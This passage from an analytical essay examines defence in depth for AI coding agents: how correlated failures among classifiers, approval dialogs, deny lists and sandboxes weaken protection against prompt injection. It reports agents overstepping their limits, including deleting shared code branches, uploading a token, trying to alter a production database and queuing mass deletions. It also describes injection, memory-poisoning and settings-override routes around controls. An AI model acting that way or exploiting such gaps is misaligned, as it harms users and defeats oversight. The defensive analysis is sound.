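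The comparison with passwords has limits. A wrong guess usually reveals nothing about how close it was, but a failed injection can help the attacker improve the next attempt, for instance if the agent starts to follow the instruction and then stops. Someone who chooses a random password can also calculate how many guesses an attacker would need, but nobody can do this for a trained model, and the results for Opus 5 show how much an estimate can change when a better attacker tries. Until someone can establish the minimum effort a successful attack requires, a low measured rate is a reason to use a model for work where failure would be tolerable, but not to give it keys whose loss would be intolerable.

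## Defence in depth and the need for independent layers

Vendors usually respond to the weaknesses of single controls by combining several. The developer's laptop might have a model trained to resist injection, a classifier, a deny list and an approval dialog, each of which sometimes fails. The less often these controls fail on the same attack, the safer the combination is than the best of them alone.

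### Military, nuclear and computing uses

The term "defence in depth" comes from military planning, where a defender arranges several lines one behind another instead of relying on the front line to hold. Unified Compliance's *Word of the Day* (2021) explains that a complex defence with many layers is harder for an enemy to defeat than a single barrier.

Nuclear engineers adopted the idea in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). At first it mainly meant putting several physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. Engineers then added measures to protect the barriers themselves and to deal with accidents that got past them. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels, each of which acts if the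 one before it fails. The last column of this table adds a rough equivalent for the laptop.

| Level | Aim in a nuclear plant | Main means | Rough equivalent on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction | A model trained to resist injection |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and monitoring systems | A classifier or approval dialog |
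| 3 | Control accidents the designers planned for | Safety systems, accident procedures | A sandbox and egress control |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their effects | Accident management | Stopping the agent and cancelling its keys |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Emergency response outside the plant | Warning customers whose data leaked |

The IAEA puts prevention first because a nuclear plant becomes less predictable once it leaves normal conditions. It still requires the later levels, since "there can be no guarantee" that an accident will stay within what the designers planned for. It also calls the independence of the levels "a key element" of defence in depth.

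Definitions in information security are looser. NIST's glossary defines *defense-in-depth* as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to establish "variable barriers across multiple layers". The definition does not require that the barriers fail independently, or that any of them limit the damage after the others have failed.

The layers around an agent do three jobs. Training, classifiers, text rules and approval dialogs are meant to prevent harmful actions, which lowers the probability *p* in the earlier calculation of expected loss. Sandboxes, egress controls and keys with narrow permissions limit the damage *D* that a harmful action can do. Logs, alerts, backups and key revocation help people detect harm and recover from it, which reduces *D* after the event, though recovery works better for deleted files than for leaked data.

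### The arithmetic

Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the shares of attacks that three preventive layers miss. An attack gets through only if all three miss it. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, the share that gets through is

> m₁ × m₂ × m₃

If three layers fail independently and each misses 10% of attacks, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Ten such layers would let through one attack in ten billion, a figure that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives for AI safety techniques under the same assumption of independence.

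Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three layers at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they call the shared fraction the beta factor. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Each layer misses 10% of attacks, and a fifth of 10% is 2%. The shared cause therefore lets 2% of attacks through all three layers.
2. Each layer also misses another 8% of attacks for reasons of its own. These come from the 98% that the shared cause does not affect, so the layer misses 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8.2%, of that group.
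3. If these other failures are independent, all three layers miss 0.082³ of the group, which is about 0.05% of all attacks.
4. The total is 2% + 0.05%, or about 2.05%.

This is about twenty times the 0.1% that independent layers would let through, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. The table compares some ways to improve the stack.

| Stack | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three layers, each missing 10%, fully independent | 0.10% |
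| Three layers, each missing 10%, a fifth of failures shared | 2.05% |
| The same with a fourth such layer | 2.00% |
| Three layers, each missing 5%, a fifth of failures shared | 1.01% |
| Three layers, each missing 10%, a fiftieth of failures shared | 0.29% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness as the first three adds almost no protection. Making every layer twice as good halves the number of successful attacks, but reducing what the layers have in common helps far more.

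### Common causes

The IAEA warns that a fire, flood or earthquake can both cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. This happened at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, when an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Veneau and colleagues, who worked for the French power company EDF, nevertheless concluded that the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth.

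Nuclear designers use different remedies for different shared causes of failure. They separate pumps physically so that one fire doesn't reach both, and they use pumps of different designs because identical pumps may have the same fault. Similarly, running a second copy of a classifier on another server protects against a server failure but not against text that both copies misclassify.

On the laptop, the deny list, a command classifier and the approval dialog all check a command before it runs, so all three can miss harmful code in a project file that `npm test` will execute. The command matches no rule on the deny list, and the classifier and the developer may see only a routine request to run the tests. An egress control does not depend on the same information, because it acts on the connection that the running program tries to make.

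A person can also be a common cause of failure. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the fences and detectors around a nuclear site are not independent layers, since they all detect or delay intruders until someone responds. Similarly, an ask rule, a classifier that refers doubtful commands to the user and a security alert may all depend on the same tired developer. One layer can also weaken another, since the developer may read a dialog less carefully after learning that a classifier has already checked the command.

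### Why attackers change the calculation

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the mathematics of unreliable components to systems that detect intruders. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be the average of θ_A(x) over all the attacks that arrive. Define θ_B(x) and Q_B in the same way for detector B. If the two detectors fail independently on any given attack, then

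> P(both miss the next attack) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. So even two detectors that never interact can fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates, because some attacks are harder than others for both.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all attacks are plain and half are disguised, and that detector A misses 2% of the plain ones and 18% of the disguised ones. Detector B also misses more disguised attacks, while detector C misses more plain ones. Each of the three misses 10% of attacks on average, so multiplying the average miss rates of any two would predict that the pair misses 1%.

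| Attacks | A alone misses | A and the similar detector both miss | A and the opposite detector both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 0.04% | 0.36% |
| Disguised | 18% | 3.24% | 0.36% |
| Half of each | 10% | 1.64% | 0.36% |

An attacker who learns the similar pair's weakness will send only disguised attacks, which nearly doubles the success rate from 1.64% to 3.24%. Against the opposite pair, the success rate is the same for both kinds of attack. The opposite pair is an example of what Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity", in which each layer should be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. They also recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, since a designer can't tell from an overall average which detectors to pair.

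Attackers choose how often each kind of attack happens, and they look for an input that defeats every layer. Accidents involve no such choice, and a tsunami strikes regardless of how easily a plant's generators flood. If a stack misses 2% of test attacks and always responds to the same attack in the same way, each attack in that 2% will work every time, so an attacker needs to find only one.

Layers may also add less to the attacker's work than multiplying their failure rates suggests. An attacker who learns nothing from failure would need 1,000 attempts, on average, to get past three independent layers that each stop nine in ten. With a private copy of the product, the attacker might see which layer stopped each attempt and work on the layers one at a time. That would take about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total, if the attacker could combine the three bypasses in one attack.

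Some security specialists conclude that probability should not be used to analyse deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because the defender still does not know which attack will come next or when. They consider probability calculations useful for comparing designs, even when nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough to predict how many attacks will succeed.

### Evidence from separately written programs

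Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. In the method they examined, several programmers work from one specification, and the system runs all their programs and accepts the majority answer. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

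Twenty-three of the programs gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, while their statistics imply about 126 times if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed together. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

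*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Layers can therefore be worth having even when they are far from independent, although multiplying their failure rates would exaggerate the benefit.

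### Evidence from language models

Classifiers and reviewer agents are often language models, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two classifiers with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of misses but increase the share that both have in common.

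Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, when independent models would have been expected to do this less than once. To calculate how many independent votes a panel of *k* models is worth, Kohli used the formula

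> k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of models with that correlation could be worth more than about 2.6. People also disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, but by Kohli's estimate, shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

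Any layer in a security stack can usually block an action by itself, without a vote among the layers. The stack's protection therefore depends on how often every layer fails at once, and testing layers two at a time cannot establish this. Suppose that three layers each miss half of all attacks, and that both layers in any pair miss a quarter, just as independent layers would. Depending on how the misses overlap, the share of attacks that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to a quarter.

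Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%, which would have made the group look safer than it was. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems.

Those experiments involved ordinary questions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested controls on agents, using 560 proposed actions that should be blocked. A set of 174 text rules missed 13.4% of them and a language model missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. When two language models each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected. Using models from different companies made little difference.

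A text rule and a model thus seem to make different mistakes, which supports combining them. But only seven actions got past both, and Yang states that "independence was not established". The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in areas they were not written for, such as cloud accounts. Most importantly, nobody adapted the actions to evade the controls. An attacker who knows the rules can avoid all of them, leaving the model as the only layer.

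Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, but it made nine catches that groups of three models had not. Someone choosing an extra layer should therefore ask what it catches that the existing ones miss.

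### Does the term excuse weak controls?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A vendor can reassure buyers by listing five controls and calling them defence in depth, without ever testing whether they fail together. The label also makes it easier to ship a weak control, since another layer is supposed to make up for it. Microsoft, for instance, applies the term to Windows features whose bypasses it does not promise to fix.

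Knight and Leveson describe earlier arguments that each program in a voting system could be less reliable than a program used alone, and even a suggestion to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. The IAEA rejects this kind of reasoning for nuclear plants. Under its rules, accident management does not excuse defects in earlier levels, and having several layers does not justify running a plant when one of them is missing.

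Extra layers can also block more harmless actions. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of them, together they could block almost 3%, and a frustrated developer may turn one of the layers off.

A stack of imperfect controls can stop many attacks. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) combined a content filter, stricter instructions and a check of the model's answers, which reduced the share of successful attacks from 73.2% to 8.7%. This is a worthwhile reduction, but the attacks that still succeeded came from a fixed set that was not adapted to the defence. The models tested are also now old, and all three layers examined text.

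The better argument for layering is that the layers can do different jobs. The table gives the expected loss per attack behind three preventive layers that each miss 10% of attacks. It uses the earlier invented costs of $500,000 for leaking the real keys and $5,000 for leaking test keys.

| Preventive layers | Real keys | Test keys |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | $500 | $5 |
| A fifth of failures shared | About $10,000 | About $100 |

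With test keys, the probability that all the layers fail together could be twenty times higher than independence implies, and the developer would still expect to lose less than with real keys behind perfectly independent layers. Limiting the damage makes the expected loss depend much less on that probability, which nobody can measure well.

Weak layers are still useful alongside the limit, because the limit cannot prevent every harm and still let the agent do useful work. An agent that can edit the project can also damage it, and a classifier or deny rule may prevent some of that damage. Preventive layers also reduce how often an attack reaches the limit, which may have flaws of its own.

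### What a stack would have to show

A vendor that claims defence in depth should begin with a particular harm, such as a stranger obtaining the keys, and trace each route to it. A control counts as a layer only on the routes that pass through it. For example, the sandbox is not a layer on a route that uses a built-in file reader running outside it.

For each route, the vendor should list what the layers depend on, including the text they examine, the models they use, their settings and the people who respond to them. Any dependency that two layers share could cause both to fail. Counting two classifiers built on the same model as two layers would require strong evidence, and a control whose settings the agent can change may not count as a layer.

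The vendor should then measure the stack as a whole. The following equation is true whether or not the layers are independent:

> P(all three miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed)

Each layer therefore needs testing on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. Ramakrishnan and Balaji added their layers one at a time, so we can roughly estimate from their results how well each layer did this. About 56% of the attacks that worked without any defence still worked after the first layer was added. Of those, 57% still worked after the second layer, and 37% of the attacks that got past both still worked after the third. A convincing test would also use attackers who adapt to the whole stack and would report results by type of attack.

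Testing can support only moderate claims. By the rule of three, showing that a whole stack lets through no more than 0.1% of a given set of attacks would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them blocked. If the layers failed independently, this would be easier, because testers could check a modest failure rate for each layer and multiply the rates. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the claimed failure rate is extremely low. A vendor therefore cannot assume independence to avoid the tests needed to establish it.

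Finally, the vendor should state the blast radius, which is the damage an attacker could do if the checks failed. For the laptop, this means assuming that the deny list, the classifier and the dialog have all failed. If the project holds the real keys and the agent can contact any server, the attacker gets the keys. If it holds only test keys, the attacker can reach the test database until the developer notices and cancels them.

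## Which layers hold once the agent has been manipulated

An attacker who injects instructions into a developer's coding agent bypasses most barriers meant to keep attackers out, because the agent already runs on the laptop with the developer's permissions. The operating system cannot tell the attacker's commands from the developer's. Some of the layers around the agent still work after it has been manipulated, but others fail along with it.

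### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write to any file in a system folder because it recorded statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the notes, and the compiler overwrote the records.

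The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler, which Hardy says "serves two masters", wrote the notes on the user's behalf and the statistics on the company's. It had no way to indicate to the operating system whose authority it was using.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the notes file, and the company would give it a separate one for the statistics. A user who could not write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

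*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same problem for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy if it uses a resource at a user's request when

> (user, resource) is not in R, but (agent, resource) is in R.

For example, an employee might ask a company's agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent might use its own access to answer. The definition does not quite fit the laptop, where the developer is allowed to read `.env` and the person without permission is whoever wrote the instruction on the documentation page. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates the problem to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted actions and is closer to the developer's situation.

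David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that, unlike classical confused deputies, they cannot be completely fixed. Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler by deciding in advance which permission each part of it should use. An agent makes that choice as it works, based partly on text from strangers, so an attacker can get it to use the wrong capability.

Software for building agents often leaves this choice to the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none applies a fixed rule to the details of each call, such as which account receives a payment. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe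 Zuvic's control refused the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had written.

### The conditional test

If an attacker has to manipulate the agent first and then get past every remaining layer, the probability of harm is

> P(agent manipulated) × P(every remaining layer fails, given that the agent is manipulated)

Training and filters on incoming text reduce the chance that an attacker manipulates the agent. The other controls protect against attackers only by stopping a manipulated agent from causing harm, so each should be measured by its chance of failing when the agent is already working for the attacker.

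Published tests often don't measure whether a layer holds after the agent has been manipulated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which made ten attempts at each of 72 injection scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If three models each faced all 720 attempts, auto mode had only about two successful attacks to prevent. The result is good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works when a model fails to resist.

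The evaluation is more informative about Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% in the mode with a reviewer agent. The protections in that mode let through about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against a Claude model, so an attacker who adapted them to Codex might do better. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

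Without such figures, a developer can still get a rough answer by asking what each control depends on.

| Control on the laptop | What it depends on | When the agent is working for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction never to reveal secrets | The model's obedience | Fails, because the model is following the attacker |
| Deny rule for `cat .env` | Text the model wrote | Fails, because the attacker can choose different text |
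| Command classifier | Text the model wrote and a second model's judgement | Stops some attacks |
| Approval dialog | A person reading text the model wrote | Stops few attacks |
| Sandbox with exceptions | Its settings and whoever grants the exceptions | Only as strong as the weaker of these |
| File permissions, or a sandbox without exceptions | The operating system | Holds |
| Egress control the agent cannot change | A proxy or the operating system, and a list of destinations | Holds for destinations that are not on the list |

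### Classifiers

A manipulated agent could describe sending the keys in `.env` to a stranger as a routine backup, and a second model checking its actions might accept that explanation. Anthropic therefore withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from its classifier, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If the agent tries to send `.env` to an unknown address, the classifier can compare that action with the user's request without reading the web page that prompted it.

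Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, came close to applying the conditional test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it, partly by studying attacks that Apollo shared. In Anthropic's test of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it missed 5.7%. These miss rates are much lower than a text rule could achieve against the same attacker, but they may rise if the attacker practises on the classifier.

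According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the same project instruction file as the agent. Anyone who can change that file can influence both models, so a single edit could cause both to fail.

### Approval fatigue

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from its earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so this does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may pay more attention to an occasional question about a whole task, although they probably reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

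An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

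The results also show that a person adds little as a second layer. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. The testers would have refused about 16 if their decisions had been independent of the classifier's.

Real attacks may be harder to notice than these commands, because an attacker can make a request look like part of the task. Claude Code explains complex commands to help users understand them. Anthropic hides the agent's descriptions of its tool calls from the classifier so that they cannot mislead it, but a person reading a dialog has no similar protection.

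Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work well when an agent slowly goes off course. It does not help if the agent sends the keys in a single step, because the developer cannot take them back.

### The phishing exercise

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the attack came through the user, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Most of the controls in the table depend on the user's judgement or apparent wishes, so they offer little protection against such an attack. An approval dialog, for instance, would have gone to an employee who had just decided to run the prompt.

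Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have held. An egress control can block the transfer regardless of why the agent attempts it, and a file restriction can keep the credentials out of the agent's reach. Auto mode now also has a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending secrets outside. The classifier still has to recognise the transfer for this rule to work.

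### Settings the agent or a repository can change

An attacker who can change a control's settings may not need to defeat the control itself. A repository can contain settings for Claude Code, including hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically. Claude Code used to read these settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker's hook would run on the laptop of a developer who had opened the repository only to review a proposed change.

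Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code now waits for the user to say whether they trust a project before it reads or runs the project's settings. Anthropic notes that Claude Code skips this check when it runs without a user present, so the check does not protect automated jobs that open strangers' code.

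The agent can usually edit the project too, so a manipulated agent could try to loosen its own restrictions. Claude Code's sandbox therefore stops shell commands from changing the settings files, and Anthropic does not let a project's settings turn on auto mode or the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.285, a project could override a user's decision to forbid retrying commands outside the sandbox. A project can still exempt some commands from the sandbox unless the user or an administrator has made sandboxing compulsory.

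Mellafe Zuvic proposes a stricter rule that no part of a security policy may come from a model's output, even output produced long before the session. By that standard, a deny list the developer asked the agent to write would not count as a control on the agent.

### Who can grant an exception

Some harmless commands fail inside a sandbox, so Claude Code has a process outside it that can run commands unsandboxed. If a sandboxed command fails, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The user decides in Manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If the command matches one of the user's allow rules, it runs outside the sandbox without further approval.

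A manipulated agent can also ask to run commands outside the sandbox. If a command is granted an exception, the developer is only as well protected as the check that allowed it, which may be a tired user, a classifier or a text rule. A strict setting prevents commands from being retried outside the sandbox, though users can still exempt particular commands in advance.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine that contained only Claude's settings folder and a work folder chosen by the user. The user's credentials stayed outside. No component had the authority to let a command run outside the virtual machine, so an attacker could not get one out by persuading the agent or the user. Anthropic did not expect office workers to be able to judge shell commands, so a fixed limit suited them better than a permission dialog.

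The sealed design was less reliable because the whole product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, but the code that the agent runs still executes inside it. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits which files and networks that code can reach. This is convincing as long as no request from the agent can widen those limits.

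Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) out of the virtual machine. They now run like other software on the computer, so the virtual machine does not limit what a manipulated agent can do through those tools. Administrators decide which servers to allow.

### Memory that outlasts the session

Manipulation can continue after a session closes. Many agents store notes about the user's preferences and earlier work, and load them into later prompts. An agent that stores an attacker's instruction as a preference may follow it days later during an unrelated task. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that outside content could plant false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

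Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested five memory systems on sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, with each task in a new session. They added one malicious instruction to a tool's output in the first session and did not intervene again. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After an automated attacker refined the instruction for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

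A test that covers only the session in which the attack arrives can miss attacks that take effect later. With the memory system Graphiti, the refined instruction worked immediately in 4% of runs but in at least one later session in 30%. Harmless memories made attacks less effective by competing with the planted one. When the agents started with a history of about 50 conversations, the attack affected no later tasks with one system and at most 5.3% with the others. With the most vulnerable system, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

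Memory changes the first factor in the conditional test, the probability that the agent is manipulated, because this depends on everything the agent has read since someone last cleared its notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks through memory. A file permission on `.env` works the same way whether the injected instruction is new or months old.

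An attack can also spread through ordinary company records. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the malicious prompt in Slack, then realised that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A user's safety instructions can be less durable than a planted memory. If a user tells Claude Code not to push code to a server, auto mode's classifier treats this as a reason to block such actions. But the instruction can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends adding a deny rule for "a hard guarantee". The harness will keep the rule, but the rule matches only the text of a command.

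### Agents that trust other agents

An agent can hand part of its work to a subagent. For example, a subagent could read the documentation page and report the new settings, so that the page itself never enters the main agent's prompt. This is safer if the report can contain only a few facts in a fixed form. A free-text report may repeat the attacker's instruction, and the main agent may then be more likely to follow it because it comes from another part of the same system instead of a stranger's web page.

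A manipulated main agent can also give a subagent a harmful task. The task would look fully authorised, because the classifier treats it as the user's message when judging the subagent's actions. To prevent this, Anthropic has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts. The classifier also checks the subagent's actions as they happen, and reviews the subagent's work before the main agent receives the report. If this final check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the report with a warning attached, so the check's effect depends on how the main agent responds.

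Limiting each agent's access separately may not be enough either, because an agent that is allowed to read a secret can include it in a message to one that is not. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which proposes limits on the authority that agents delegate, cites research suggesting that access control alone may not prevent such leaks.

David C describes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If developers applied this to a chain of agents, a report based on the documentation page would carry only the privileges of the page's author, however many agents had rewritten it. This would protect the keys, but an agent that had read the page could no longer run `npm install` for the developer.

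### Whether the test is too harsh

The conditional test assumes an attacker, but many failures do not involve one. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeager models and has tuned auto mode's classifier mainly to catch such behaviour and honest mistakes.

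The classifier seems to help with these failures. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The often-quoted 17% miss rate for overeager actions is based on only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%.

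A layer can therefore fail the conditional test and still be worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent without any controls would leak the keys ten times in 100,000 sessions, nine times by accident and once because of an attack. A deny rule that stops 95% of the accidents and none of the attacks would cut the ten leaks to about 1.5, a reduction of 86%. If attacks became ten times as common, the same rule would cut 19 leaks to about 10.5, a reduction of only 45%. A file permission that blocked the agent's access to the keys would prevent all the leaks in both cases.

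Instructions, text rules and routine approval dialogs help mainly against mistakes, and the developer should ignore them when estimating what an attacker could do. A classifier also stops some attacks, but the developer cannot know how many attacks a determined attacker would get past it. Limits enforced by the operating system work against both attacks and mistakes, because they do not depend on why the agent is acting.

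But those limits cannot replace the weaker layers, because an agent can also do harm with permissions it needs for its work. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

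## What sandboxes and network limits guarantee

Limits that the operating system enforces still hold after an attacker has manipulated the agent, because they do not depend on anything the agent writes. They can therefore provide a guarantee, but only under assumptions about the software that enforces them, its settings and the routes it leaves open, and each of these assumptions has failed in practice.

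### How the limits work

To read a file or open a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox attaches restrictions to a process, and the kernel applies them to that process and every process it starts, whatever command the agent typed. If `npm install` runs a script that starts another program, the same restrictions cover all three. NVIDIA recommends controls at this level because attackers often use an approved tool to run a restricted one.

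*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, classifies sandboxes by where the boundary lies. The simplest kind shares the kernel of the computer it protects. Claude Code's sandbox works this way, using Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. Ordinary containers also share the kernel, although a program inside one can normally see only that container's files and processes.

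gVisor hardens a container by adding a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls. Code inside the container then has less direct contact with the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs on the company's servers in claude.ai, its chat product, and keeps the container's files only for the session.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones, gives it separate memory and devices. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Claude Cowork uses Apple's hypervisor on Macs and Microsoft's on Windows. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside that kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine. Anthropic deliberately kept the other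 four simple because the outer two provide most of the protection.

An egress control often works together with the sandbox, which blocks direct connections so that the proxy is the only route out.

### The guarantees and their assumptions

For all these mechanisms, the attacker class A can be anyone who controls every program inside the sandbox, including someone who dictates each command the agent runs. The property P and the software that must work correctly differ between mechanisms.

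| Mechanism | Property P | Software and hardware that must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | No process inside writes outside the permitted folders or opens a forbidden connection | The computer's own kernel |
| Container with gVisor | No process inside reaches files on the host that the container was not given | gVisor, and the parts of the host's kernel that it uses |
| Virtual machine | No process inside reaches the host's memory or unshared files, even with full control of the inner kernel | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the processor |
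| Egress control | No connection goes to a destination that is not on the list | The proxy, and whatever blocks the other routes out |

The guarantee in every row also depends on the settings being what the developer thinks they are. If someone has left the network on by mistake, even a kernel with no bugs will let the agent use it.

P is also narrower than what the developer wants, which is that no stranger obtains the keys. P rules out only connections to unlisted destinations, so the developer still has to assume that nobody can do harm through the files and destinations that the sandbox permits.

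The project folder is one of those permitted paths. Zed's *Sandboxing* warns that the agent may write code there that later runs outside the sandbox, for example when the editor analyses the project or the developer builds it in an ordinary terminal. The sandbox's guarantee would still hold, because it covers only the processes inside the sandbox. Zed recommends reviewing the agent's changes and turning off editor features that execute code from the project.

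### Keeping the keys out

Many sandboxes let the agent read `.env`. Claude Code's sandbox allows reads by default, and Zed's lets terminal commands read most of the file system. When the agent can read the keys in that file, the developer depends entirely on the network limit to stop it from sending them out.

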